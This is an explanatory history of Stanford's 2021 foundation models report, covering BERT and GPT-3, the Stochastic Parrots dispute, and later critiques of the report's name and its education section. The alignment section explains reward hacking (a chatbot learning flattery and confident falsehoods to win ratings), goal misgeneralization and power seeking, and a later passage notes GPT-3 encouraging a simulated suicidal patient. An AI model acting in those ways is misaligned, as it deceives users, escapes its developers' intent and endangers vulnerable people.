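# The 2021 "foundation models" report and how academic AI research took up the risks of large models

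## What were large pretrained models by mid-2021, and who was already worried about them?

A foundation model is an AI model that developers train once, on a broad body of data, and then adapt to many different uses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report from a new research center at Stanford University, introduced the term in August 2021. The models themselves were a few years older. Most of the well-known ones were large language models, which are neural networks that predict missing or upcoming words in text. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and these models had millions or billions of them. By mid-2021 Google used a large language model in its search engine, and most academic research on language relied on a handful of them. Two groups of researchers were already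 worried. Critics in AI ethics and linguistics objected to the models' cost, the data used to train them and the effects of fluent text that no person wrote. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how AI systems come to pursue goals that nobody intended, worried more about what later, more capable systems might do.

### Pretraining and adaptation

In self-supervised learning, the training task comes from the data itself. For example, a computer can delete a word from existing text, as in "The plot was so dull that I fell ___ halfway through," and a model learns to fill the gap. The deleted word is the answer, so a computer can produce millions of these exercises without anyone labeling them by hand.

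The network starts with random parameters, so its first predictions are useless. After each prediction, the training procedure compares it with the real word and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability the network gives that word. Over billions of words, the parameters come to reflect many regularities of grammar and topic, including that dull plots and falling asleep tend to be mentioned together. This first stage, which is also the most expensive, is called pretraining.

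BERT, a Google model from October 2018, is the standard example. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a 3.3-billion-word collection of books and English Wikipedia pages, and trained the network to recover them from the text on both sides. Their larger version had 340 million parameters and took four days to pretrain on 64 of Google's specialized chips.

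A machine that fills gaps in sentences has few uses in itself. The second stage, adaptation, turns it into something that does a particular job, which researchers call a downstream task. Suppose a film website wants to sort reviews into favorable and unfavorable ones. One way is fine-tuning, which means further training on labeled examples of the task. Devlin and colleagues did this with 67,000 sentences from movie reviews that people had marked as positive or negative. For each sentence the larger BERT computes a list of 1,024 numbers, C, which serves as a summary. The researchers added a small table of weights, W, with one row of 1,024 numbers for each of the two labels, and calculated

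p = softmax(CWᵀ)

Multiplying C by each row of W gives a score for each label, and the softmax function converts the two scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and all of BERT's parameters to raise the probability of the correct label. W's 2,048 numbers are the only ones not already learned in pretraining.

The fine-tuned model classified 94.9% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 93.2% for the best earlier system. This gain was small, but the same pretrained model, with similarly small additions, set records on eleven tasks. Fine-tuning for any of them took at most an hour on a single cloud machine.

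Prompting needs no further training. The user writes the task into the model's input, for instance by putting "Is this review positive or negative?" after a review, and a model that predicts the next word continues with an answer. The user can also put some solved examples first. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, called this in-context learning: the model does a new task from a description or a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. They called it zero-shot when the input contains only an instruction, one-shot when it contains one solved example, and few-shot when it contains more, typically 10 to 100. "Learning" may be too strong a word, since Brown and colleagues left open whether the model picks up the task on the spot or recognizes a pattern from its training data.

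### From word embeddings to GPT-3

Self-supervised learning on text was well established before BERT. In the early 2010s, it usually produced word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. Their weakness is that a word has the same list wherever it appears, so "plot" is represented identically in "the plot of a film" and "a plot of land". By 2018, several models, including OpenAI's first GPT, computed a different list for each occurrence of a word based on its context.

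The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, let these models grow. It makes good use of chips that do many calculations at once, so developers could train far larger networks than before. Few people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, thought it had much promise at first. In interviews with Quanta Magazine (2025), Ellie Pavlick of Brown University recalled colleagues dismissing the design as "all just hacks", and Thomas McCoy of Yale remembered his research team deciding that transformers would not last.

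BERT, a transformer, changed their minds, partly because of its size. Devlin and colleagues pretrained a series of networks that differed only in size and fine-tuned each on the movie reviews. Accuracy on held-out sentences rose from 88.4% with the smallest network to 93.7% with the largest. Larger networks did better even on a task with only 3,600 labeled examples.

Google published BERT's code and trained parameters, so a university group without the means to pretrain a model could download it and fine-tune it in an afternoon. Research changed abruptly. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that many projects were dropped. Anna Rogers, then a postdoctoral researcher, recalled her group concluding that it would have to work on BERT because everyone else did. Bommasani and colleagues describe language modeling as a subarea of NLP before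 2019 and the foundation of the field afterwards. Researchers had once designed separate systems for movie reviews and for answering questions. Now they built both from the same pretrained parameters, and almost all the leading NLP systems were adaptations of BERT or one of a few similar models.

OpenAI trained its models to predict the next word instead of a hidden one. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 could summarize, translate and answer questions to some degree from prompts alone. It did much worse than specialized systems, getting only 4% of one set of factual questions right. OpenAI still withheld the full model at first, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, and released GPT-2 in stages.

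GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. On a trivia test where the model could not look up answers, Brown and colleagues measured 64.3% accuracy with only an instruction, 68.0% with one solved example and 71.2% with several. The last score matched the best models that other researchers had fine-tuned for that test. GPT-3 still did badly at some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. But users could now set up a rough movie-review classifier by typing a few lines of text. Bommasani and colleagues later used this ability as their leading example of "emergence", meaning behavior that arises from training without anyone building it in.

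Researchers who had spent their careers on such tasks were shaken. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on his recent students' dissertation topics and judged that he could reproduce five years' work in about a month. Christopher Potts of Stanford set out to show his group that GPT-3 was a party trick, but ended up telling them it was much more than that. Studying GPT-3 also posed a new difficulty, because OpenAI sold access to the model but kept its parameters private. Academics were running experiments on a commercial product they could not inspect, which Rogers called "product testing for free".

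### The "Stochastic Parrots" critics

Researchers were already arguing over whether language models understand anything. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a hyperintelligent octopus that picks up the patterns in messages between people on land. They argued that it might imitate the messages fluently and still have no idea what life on land is like. A model trained only on text, they said, is in the same position because it has access to the form of language but never to the meaning. Michael wrote a long rebuttal to the paper.

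That same year Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, asked Bender whether she knew of any papers on the drawbacks of ever larger language models. Bender told Quanta Magazine that Gebru's colleagues kept insisting that OpenAI's model was bigger and that Google's had to be bigger still. The two wrote a paper on the subject with several others, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). It reviews existing research, without new experiments, and asks whether the field should be building these models at all.

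"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with energy use. It cited an earlier estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. That is an extreme case; an ordinary training run for the smaller BERT needed about as much energy as one flight across the United States. The paper's argument about fairness depends less on the exact figure. People in the Maldives, much of which may be under water by 2100, bear some of the harm from training English models, yet nobody is building a comparable model in their language, Dhivehi.

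The longest part of the case concerns data. A huge collection of web text can be a poor sample of what people think, because some people write far more of the web than others and developers then filter what they collect. The training text for GPT-2 came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that two-thirds of American Reddit users were men. The builders of another large dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex, which probably removed many pages that gay and transgender people had written for one another. Models learn the biases in the text that remains. According to Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, when researchers had GPT-3 complete a sentence containing the word "Muslims", more than 60% of the completions involved violence. Bender and colleagues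 added that nobody can check for such problems in a dataset too large to document. They recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as the budget covers.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its description of a language model as a system that strings words together according to how often such sequences occur in its training text, without reference to meaning ("stochastic" means governed by probability). Readers supply the meaning themselves, out of habit, and may trust a text for which no person is answerable. The paper gives the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". It also argues that researchers were wasting effort. About 26% of a sample of papers from the main NLP conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and the paper questions whether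 beating successive tests of understanding brought anyone closer to a machine that understands.

The most disputed claim was that no understanding takes place in language models, and the evidence for it is uneven. Researchers had shown that models did well on certain tests by using accidental cues in the questions. This discredits those test scores, but the claim about language models in general rests on the argument about form and meaning. The objections about cost, data and accountability would hold even if the claim were wrong. Many people nevertheless accepted or rejected the paper as a whole. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India thought it raised issues the field had neglected, and she was dismayed that researchers formed camps for and against it.

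By the time the paper appeared in March 2021, both leaders of Google's ethical AI team were gone. Gebru announced on December 2, 2020 that the company had forced her out. Fortune (2020) reported that she and Google agree the dispute began when Google asked her to withdraw the paper. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that Google had accepted her resignation. But Gebru said that she had asked to discuss a leaving date after her vacation and that Google had fired her.

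Dean objected that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Google had only one day to review it. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft had 128 references and did mention work on cutting computing costs and measuring bias, but called those efforts insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

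Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, on February 19, 2021. Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that she had used software to search company emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google accused her of removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. The published paper lists one of its four authors as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", while Bender's slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2021) give the name as Margaret Mitchell. Bender, who had tenure at a university, feared a chilling effect because so many specialists in AI ethics worked for the companies whose products they were supposed to examine.

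### AI alignment researchers

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than today's. This is difficult because developers cannot write their intentions directly into a neural network. They choose data and a measure of success, and training may produce a system that scores well on that measure in ways nobody wanted. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) treats this as accidental misspecification, in which what the designer implements differs from what the designer intended. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to earn high ratings from its users. If flattery and confident falsehoods get higher ratings than honest answers, training will reinforce them, even though the company wanted honesty.

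Alignment researchers call this reward hacking or objective gaming. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists two further risks. In goal misgeneralization, a system pursues a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it in new situations. Power seeking is the most worrying risk for very capable systems, because tools, resources and control over others are useful for almost any goal, so a system might try to acquire them whatever its developers asked for.

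The alignment worry grows as systems become more capable, and the two groups had different expectations about how capable they would become. Bender and colleagues doubted that larger language models led toward machine understanding. Sam Bowman, then a professor at New York University, checked results for a public ranking of language systems and noticed that more and more of the gains came from using old ideas at a larger scale. He concluded that scale would produce "pretty powerful general systems" and that the stakes would rise with it. He was right about the power, and sooner than most of his colleagues expected. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, whole lines of NLP research lost their purpose within days.

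In early 2021 there was little evidence for the alignment worry, at least for language models. *Alignment of Language Agents* described many cases of AI systems gaming their objectives when acting on a person's behalf, but only the first signs of this in systems that communicate through language. It found few methods for preventing the problem in either kind of system.

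## What did the Stanford center and its report set out to do?

In March 2021, the month "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared, Stanford students, faculty and researchers formed an informal group to discuss large pretrained models. By August the group had become the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and had written a report of more than 200 pages. The group wanted to describe a change in AI that had barely begun, and wanted universities to have a larger role in a technology that companies were building almost alone.

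### How an informal group became a center

The project grew partly out of a wish to catch up with industry. In the winter of 2020–21 Christopher Ré, a Stanford computer scientist, suggested building a model like GPT-3 at the university, and Percy Liang, an associate professor of computer science, joined him. Rishi Bommasani, a doctoral student who worked on the project, recalled in a 2022 Stanford podcast episode that the team discovered how many people across the university were interested in the same models for different reasons. Liang asked specialists in each area to write one page on the problems they saw, but nobody kept to that length.

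Bommasani and colleagues described gaps in understanding of everything from how the technology worked to how to think about its ethics, and found no publication that covered the whole subject. Over the summer, the one-page summaries grew into 26 sections by more than 100 authors. Liang conceived the overall framing, and he and Bommasani led the writing.

Stanford announced the center, part of its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), together with the report on August 18, 2021. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021), the center brought together more than 175 researchers from over ten departments, with Liang as director. Liang said the center would build foundation models as well as study them. It would also develop open tools for training and evaluating the models, so that people outside the large companies could criticize and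 improve them.

A workshop followed on August 23 and 24. Its speakers were a deliberately mixed group, including Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired six months earlier (Stanford CRFM, 2021). Mitchell's talk was titled "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI". Some researchers disliked the name "foundation models", and the argument over it drew attention away from the report's contents.

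The report has four parts. Six sections cover capabilities, such as language, vision and robotics, and three cover applications in healthcare, law and education. Eleven cover the technology, and the last six cover society, including inequity, misuse and the environment. A different team wrote each section, and Bommasani was proud that economists had written about economics and medical faculty about medicine. The report notes that not all of its contributors hold all the views in it, so a claim in the education section, for instance, is the view of that section's eleven authors and not necessarily the center's.

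Christopher Potts, who led the section on philosophy, told Bommasani in the Stanford podcast that he had thought of the report as a counterweight to the large technology companies. Many critics on Twitter, however, saw Stanford as an ally of those companies. Bommasani acknowledged that the university had close ties to Google, and that the authors could have made clear that no company had paid for the report. When the center revised the report in July 2022, it added a statement that CRFM received money from Google, Microsoft and the McGovern Foundation, though not directly for this work.

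Quotations from the report below follow the July 2022 revision, which is sometimes more guarded than the original. The August 2021 version said that access to existing models "will not help us design better architectures", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Foundation models risk exacerbating ML's ethical challenges*, while the revision said only that it "might not be enough".

### The central argument

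Bommasani and colleagues build their case on two trends, emergence and homogenization. They use "emergence" to mean behavior that nobody explicitly built in, while other writers use it for abilities that appear as models grow. Homogenization is the spread of the same methods across many applications. They say AI has moved toward more of both since the 1990s, first with machine learning, then deep learning and now foundation models.

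Before machine learning, a programmer who wanted to sort a film website's reviews had to write rules for telling favorable ones from unfavorable ones. From the 1990s, a general learning algorithm could learn from labeled reviews how much weight to give each clue. The same algorithm worked for many other tasks, but specialists still had to decide what counted as a clue, for example by writing code to spot a "not" before an adjective.

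Deep learning, which took off around 2010, removed most of that work. A neural network takes in the raw words and learns which combinations of them matter. Developers could use one network design, or architecture, for many purposes, though they often trained a separate network for each. With foundation models, they adapt the same trained network to many purposes, as they have done with BERT. Training now also produces whole abilities, such as GPT-3's in-context learning, which, according to the report, nobody had anticipated.

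Bommasani and Liang (2021) point out in *Reflections on Foundation Models* that when many applications share a few models, researchers can concentrate on making those models more robust or less biased, and every application benefits. This matters most in fields such as medicine, where data for any single task may be scarce.

The danger comes from the two trends together. A foundation model's abilities emerge from training, so its developers do not know everything it can do or how it will fail. Liang said in Axios' *AI's shaky foundations* (2021) that developers collect a great deal of data, build a huge model, "and then you go in and discover what it can do". They pass on any flaw they miss to everyone who builds on the model. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that "aggressive homogenization through these models is risky business".

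In 2021 the evidence was stronger for some parts of this argument than for others. NLP had clearly come to depend on a few models, and researchers were already using the same kind of network for images, speech and protein sequences. It was also clear that nobody understood these models well. But the report's claim that adapted models "blindly" inherit any flaw goes further than its evidence, and other parts of the report explain how a developer can catch a flaw before it reaches users. Researchers later studied how often flaws get through and whether systems with a common model fail the same people.

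### Five stages from data to product

Most people encounter a foundation model only through a product built on it, so Bommasani and colleagues treat the model as one part of an "ecosystem" with five stages: data creation, data curation, training, adaptation and deployment.

In data creation, people write emails, articles and posts, often with no thought of training a model. Curation turns this material into a dataset. Even the most permissive crawl of the internet involves choices about what to keep, and the report says that AI researchers undervalue this work, while training gets most of the credit. In adaptation, a developer makes the model into a working system, often adding parts such as a filter for abusive text or a check of the model's answers against reliable documents. Deployment puts the system in front of users. A careful company starts with a small share of them to find problems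 before they affect everyone.

The scheme helps make vague questions more specific. Someone who asks whether a foundation model is ethical may be asking whether people agreed to the use of their writing, which concerns data creation. They may instead object that the dataset leaves out a dialect, or that a company released a chatbot without a filter. Different organizations may be responsible for each of these problems, and a remedy at one stage may not help with a problem at another.

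The report also separates research from deployment. The public learns about foundation models mainly from papers and demonstrations, but the models affect people directly through products, which companies run by their own rules and often on private data. Some of these products are easy to overlook because they are upgrades to old ones, as when Google added BERT to its search engine. The report calls for warning labels on research models that are unfit for use, and for much more rigorous testing and auditing of deployed ones. A model can move from research to deployment quickly. GPT-3 began as a research project, and by August 2021, VentureBeat reported, developers were using it in more than 300 apps.

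The people who train foundation models may have no idea what others will build with them. The report advises them to "think ecosystem, act model" by testing a model on a set of tasks that stands in for its likely uses and publishing the results. A supplier of metal or plastic similarly provides a data sheet for engineers who will use the material in ways the supplier cannot foresee. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because a model's fairness, unlike a steel bar's strength, depends a good deal on where and how someone uses it. The report acknowledges that nobody can fully assess a model's harms without knowing how people will deploy it.

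### Intrinsic bias and extrinsic harm

The section on inequity applies the same thinking to discrimination. It distinguishes *intrinsic bias*, a property of the foundation model itself, from *extrinsic harm*, which is harm to people who use a particular application or are subject to its decisions. Researchers can measure intrinsic bias directly in the model, but it hurts nobody until a developer adapts the model and puts it to use.

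Intrinsic bias can mean that a model associates a group with a stereotype, or that it was trained on too little text by or about the group to handle such text well. It can also mean that the model treats one group's outlook as the default, as BERT appears to do with an English-speaking perspective. Extrinsic harms include insults from a chatbot, translations that refer to a woman as a man, and systems that work worse for certain groups. For instance, speech recognition makes more mistakes with African American English, so people who speak it get less use out of voice assistants. They may be harmed more seriously if an employer uses the software in job interviews or a court uses it to transcribe proceedings.

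The distinction matters most when someone has to remedy the harm. Suppose a hiring tool built on a foundation model rates qualified women too low. The fault may lie in the original training data, in the examples that the tool's developer used for fine-tuning, or in both. If it lies in the foundation model, other companies' tools probably share it, and only the model's provider can remove it at the source. But in 2021 application developers had no established way to report such a problem to the provider, and no law or custom settled who owed the women a remedy. The report also offered few technical remedies and called existing methods for measuring or reducing intrinsic bias "brittle or ineffectual".

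They nevertheless expected intrinsic bias to account for much of the harm, because adaptation changes the foundation model comparatively little. Later research supports this only in part, and more for prompting than for fine-tuning, which was the usual method of adaptation when the report came out. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) measured both kinds of bias with the same metrics and found that biases in a pretrained model can carry over when users adapt it by prompting. According to the paper, earlier studies had mostly found no significant transfer through fine-tuning.

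### When not to build

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had asked whether researchers should be building ever larger language models at all. Bommasani and colleagues take up the question in a short passage of the Stanford report's ethics section. They begin with the point that technology is not an outside force like gravity, because engineers choose what to make. Engineers can also choose not to build something, or to build it differently, for example by making models cheaper to run instead of larger.

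"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" draws on the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects. The principle of beneficence gives a reason to stop when a project is likely to do more harm than good or to help nobody. Respect for persons means that a community may turn down a more accurate or efficient system because its members prefer to deal with a human being. This principle also covers people whose data goes into the models. The Stanford report argues that they should be able to rule out particular uses of their data, and to withdraw consent if developers find a new use that nobody had thought of when they gave it.

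A familiar objection to refusing to build a dubious system is that someone else will build it, probably with less care. The report answers that integrity matters, so it makes a difference whether you do a bad thing yourself, even if another person would have done it in your place. This is a reasonable answer for an engineer deciding whether to take part, but it does not show that refusing would prevent any harm. The report acknowledges that once one company builds the most effective version of such a system, competitors that hold back are at a disadvantage. It therefore considers the profession as a whole, and finds that it lacks what medicine has, such as a widely accepted oath, a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, and ethics boards that must approve research.

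The passage gives developers considerations to weigh but no rule for deciding a case, and it is somewhat at odds with the center's plan to build foundation models of its own. Bommasani and Liang tried to reconcile the two after critics accused the center of treating the models as inevitable. They considered the models' "trajectory" open to change. For instance, developers could stop scraping data indiscriminately, and control over the models could be shared more widely. Bommasani and Liang were proposing reform, which gave people who doubted that anyone should build such models no reason to be satisfied.

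### Education as an example

The education section applies the report's argument to a single field. It begins with the cost of teaching a student, which was rising faster than prices in general, and the $1.6 trillion that Americans owed in private education debt. Software could help, but developers had been making a separate tool for each narrow task, and each tool needed its own large dataset. A foundation model with some knowledge of many subjects might handle all of those tasks.

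The report's main example in education is giving feedback on a student's work. To do this, a model has to know the subject and also "notice", a term teachers use for working out why a student made a mistake. Suppose a child answers 26 + 19 with 315. The child has added 6 and 9 to get 15, added 2 and 1 to get 3, and written the results side by side. A good teacher sees that the child does not yet know how to carry. The report described foundation models as already useful for subject knowledge. A system built partly on one had graded a Stanford computer science midterm as well as human teaching assistants did. Noticing remained largely unexplored, and the report suggested that models might learn it, along with good teaching technique, from instructors' comments, lecture videos and question-and-answer forums such as StackOverflow, which is used by programmers.

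The report also raised concerns that administrators would use foundation models to replace teachers, that students would pass off a model's work as their own, and that the models might leak private records.

Su Lin Blodgett and Michael Madaio of Microsoft Research thought the whole approach was wrong. Blodgett had sat on the workshop's first panel. That October, *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (Blodgett and Madaio, 2021) replied to the original version of the section. It began with the promise of cheap education for everyone, which reformers had earlier made about radio, television and computers. Free online university courses were the latest disappointment, since most of the people who took and completed them were already well educated and lived in rich countries. Blodgett and Madaio saw no reason to expect better from foundation models.

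Later evidence on the narrower question of whether AI can teach cheaply favors the Stanford report, with a large qualification. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with expert human tutors among 2,383 people practicing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The gains were statistically equivalent, and one AI tutor achieved them at less than a nine-hundredth of the cost. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, describes a smaller trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who had help from an AI tutor later solved 66.2% of new problems, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors.

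The design of the tool matters, however. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such experiments, includes a trial with 839 Turkish high school students. Those who practiced mathematics with plain GPT-4 solved more exercises than classmates without AI, but then did worse than them on an exam taken unaided. A version instructed to act as a tutor had no measurable effect on exam scores. None of these results shows whether AI narrows the gap between rich and poor students, which was Blodgett and Madaio's main concern.

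They also feared that a few models would spread one idea of good teaching everywhere. The data that the Stanford report proposed using already contained such ideas. Lecture videos favor explanation over hands-on work, and StackOverflow has a reputation for driving away beginners and women. Models trained mostly on standard English might also push students who speak other varieties to write their essays in standard English.

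Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) found a related problem in *Marked Pedagogies*. Dorottya Demszky had co-written the Stanford report's education section. The researchers had four language models comment on 600 essays by eighth-graders, and varied only what they told the models about the student. When the prompt identified the writer as Black or Hispanic, as an English learner or as having a learning disability, the comments often contained more praise and less useful criticism of the same essay. The effect was smaller and less consistent when the prompt gave only a name, and the models were no longer the newest by 2026. But all four showed similar patterns, even though they came from two companies. The result supports the worry about bias more than the worry about uniformity, because the models treated students differently when they should have treated them alike.

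Blodgett and Madaio also objected to the section's language, which described students as "understanding" a subject and models as "understanding" both the subject and the students. They agreed with Bender and Koller that language models understand nothing, and they feared that using the same word for both would lead teachers to trust the software too much. A good teacher also knows things about a pupil's life that appear in no dataset. To give a model this knowledge, developers would have to collect ever more information about children.

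Their last major objection was that teachers and students would have little say. Communities argue in public about what schools should teach, but the companies that can afford to train a foundation model choose its data and its tests. Teachers would be involved only at the end, as users. The objection underestimated how much people can do at the adaptation stage. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) let instructors design AI tools for their own courses, with technical help. The tools included role-playing exercises and coaches that ask questions before giving answers. Across some 7,200 students, scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student past about 63% of an unaided class if scores follow a bell curve.

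The trial supports Blodgett and Madaio's belief that teachers' knowledge of their students is valuable, although it did not compare the instructors' designs with a standard tool in the same courses. It also shows that teachers can shape what a foundation model does in their classrooms, though the instructors had no say in what the underlying models had learned.

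## Was "foundation model" a misleading name?

Blodgett and Madaio objected to the Stanford report's use of the word "understanding", but many more people objected to the term "foundation model" itself. They had three complaints, often made together: the models already had a name, the new one made them sound trustworthy, and it would draw attention and money away from other research. These complaints are separate, since a new kind of model might need a name and get a bad one, and a bad name might not affect funding.

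### How Stanford chose the name

The researchers at CRFM first looked for a suitable existing term. According to Bommasani and Liang, "large language model" was too narrow, because the center was also interested in models of images, computer code and proteins. "Self-supervised model" described only the training method, and "pretrained model" suggested that everything important happened after pretraining. Bommasani and colleagues also considered "general-purpose model", which conveyed that one model could do many jobs but not that it was unfinished until someone adapted it.

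Bommasani said in the 2022 Stanford podcast that he expected foundation models to spread from language to the rest of AI. He compared this to the popular account of deep learning, in which it caught on in computer vision and then spread to other areas.

The center drew up a long list of new names, including base model, platform model, inframodel, polymodel, generalist model and universal model. Another candidate, "pluripotent model", borrowed a word from biology, where a pluripotent cell can develop into almost any tissue in the body. The center debated the names for several weeks, including in a tournament where everyone there had a say. It settled on "foundation model", though that was not everyone's favorite.

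The word "foundation" had two advantages. A foundation is of little use until builders put something on top, and they have to lay it well because everything above depends on it. Bommasani and colleagues wanted to convey the importance of "architectural stability, safety, and security", and most of the other names didn't suggest that developers should take care. But they added that nobody yet knew whether existing models were sound.

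Bommasani and Liang also explained why they had not written "foundational". A foundational idea supplies the basic principles of a subject, and they did not believe that these models did so for AI. They pointed out that people speak of "shaky foundations", whereas "shaky and foundational" sounds wrong. The distinction is fair but easy to miss. Many people found "foundational model" more natural to say, and Stanford CRFM had advertised its workshop with talk of a "sweeping paradigm shift in AI", so it is not surprising that some of the audience thought the center was announcing the foundation of AI.

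### Grounding and reliability

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the name was misleading. Marcus and Davis, in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, quote what he told the workshop: "These models are castles in the air. They have no foundations whatsoever."

Malik was milder in his written *Response on "Foundation Models"*. He said he liked the method, which his own group had used in 2014 to pretrain a network on one collection of images and then fine-tune it to detect objects in another. He also thought language models were useful for translation and speech recognition. He objected to the idea that they could be a template for all AI research, but acknowledged that the Stanford authors might not have meant to go that far.

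Malik's reason was that the models lacked grounding, meaning a connection between words and the physical world. Many cognitive scientists think that intelligence develops through sensing and acting with a body. A baby sees, grasps and drops many cups before it learns the word "cup", whereas a language model learns the word without ever encountering a cup. Malik doubted that researchers who neglected perception, action and everyday physics would get beyond systems for narrow tasks, though he did not think that AI had to copy a baby's development.

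Bommasani and Liang agreed that grounding mattered but replied that foundation models could have it. OpenAI's CLIP had learned from pictures paired with text, and another model, MERLOT, from YouTube videos with transcribed speech. Other researchers had combined a language model with a neural network that models how physical objects behave. These examples answer the objection that foundation models learn only from text. They answer Malik's point about action less well, because a model trained on videos of cups has still never picked one up.

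Robotics has remained a small part of the field. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cataloged 1,629 foundation models released by 2024, and only 1.9% were for robots. But Malik's doubt about narrow tasks has not held up. By 2026, models that had never handled an object were doing a wide range of professional work, including much of the programming at the companies that made them.

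Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, were more concerned with reliability. Someone who writes a web browser can rely on the operating system to store a file and return it unchanged. Marcus and Davis thought a foundation for AI should be similarly dependable, and they found GPT-3 far less so. They gave it a story about a thirsty person with a bad cold who absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die.

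They listed seven things that a general intelligence would need. It would have to keep track of the state of the world, such as what is in the glass, and hold general knowledge in a form it could reuse. It would have to work out how things are related (the two juices are now mixed) and understand a long phrase from its parts. It would need common sense about time, space and causes, and the ability to reason from what it knows: if the mixture is not poisonous, drinking it is unlikely to kill anyone. Finally, it would need a grasp of human values. When a group testing GPT-3 as a source of medical advice posed as a suicidal patient, the model had encouraged suicide.

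Several of Marcus and Davis's claims about what the models could not do are now out of date. They wrote that foundation models were "lousy at arithmetic" and had no natural way to use databases. They said it was not obvious how one could even answer "How much is 1256 Indian rupees in Danish Krone?" Chatbots now answer such questions routinely. The model writes a request for the exchange rate, another program looks it up, and the model either multiplies the numbers itself or passes them to a calculator. By 2026 models were solving open problems in mathematics. Nobody built the seven elements into them one by one, though the networks may have learned something equivalent to some of them in training.

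The complaint about reliability does not depend on these examples, because a very capable model can still fail unpredictably. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, collected evidence that small changes in a prompt's wording that would matter little to a person could greatly change a model's answer. A 2022 evaluation led by Liang found this sensitivity in all 30 language models it tested. Those models are old now, but the problem persists. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) surveyed the papers at a leading machine learning conference and reported that much of the work was about whether models could do impressive things reliably, cheaply and safely.

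Marcus and Davis also noticed the admission in the Stanford report that nobody understood the quality of the foundation. Liang defended the name to Tech Brew by saying that the word describes what a thing is for, not how good it is: "in fact, they are shaky foundations". He was right about the English, since a house can have a bad foundation. But his colleagues had also chosen the word for its associations with stability and safety. They used it to mean both that other systems rested on the models and that the models ought to be sound, and a reader could easily think it meant the models already were sound. The critics had the better case on the narrow question of whether the name implied quality.

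Some critics proposed more modest names. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, suggested "large base models". Margaret Mitchell preferred to think of the models as "support structures", and said that in a truly human-centered AI the foundation would be people. Stanford had itself considered "base model", which would also have conveyed that other systems are built on these models, while suggesting less solidity. The term now commonly refers more narrowly to a pretrained model that its developer has not yet trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

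### A new name for language models?

Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, objected to the new name for large language models. "They renamed something that already had a name," she told Tech Brew. She called the change an attempt at erasure, because someone who searched for "foundation model" would not find the history of criticism that included Google's firing of Timnit Gebru. This was probably true in August 2021, when the term was only days old.

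Bommasani and Liang conceded that the new term might weaken or even erase earlier criticism, and proposed that people who used it supply the history themselves. They also argued that the name made the criticism more serious. A bias in a language model matters more if thousands of products depend on the model than if it is used only in research, and "foundation" makes that dependence clear in a way that "large language model" does not. They recommended keeping the older term for large models of language and using "foundation model" for the wider class.

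It is easier now to judge whether there was a wider class worth naming. In 2021 most well-known foundation models were language models, and Tech Brew corrected an article that had implied all foundation models were. Of the 1,629 models that Trišović and colleagues cataloged, 51% were language models, 18% were vision models and 16% dealt with biology. Vision models accounted for 62% of the use they found in scientific papers, and language models for 25%. The name "large language model" would have left out about half of the class and most of its scientific uses.

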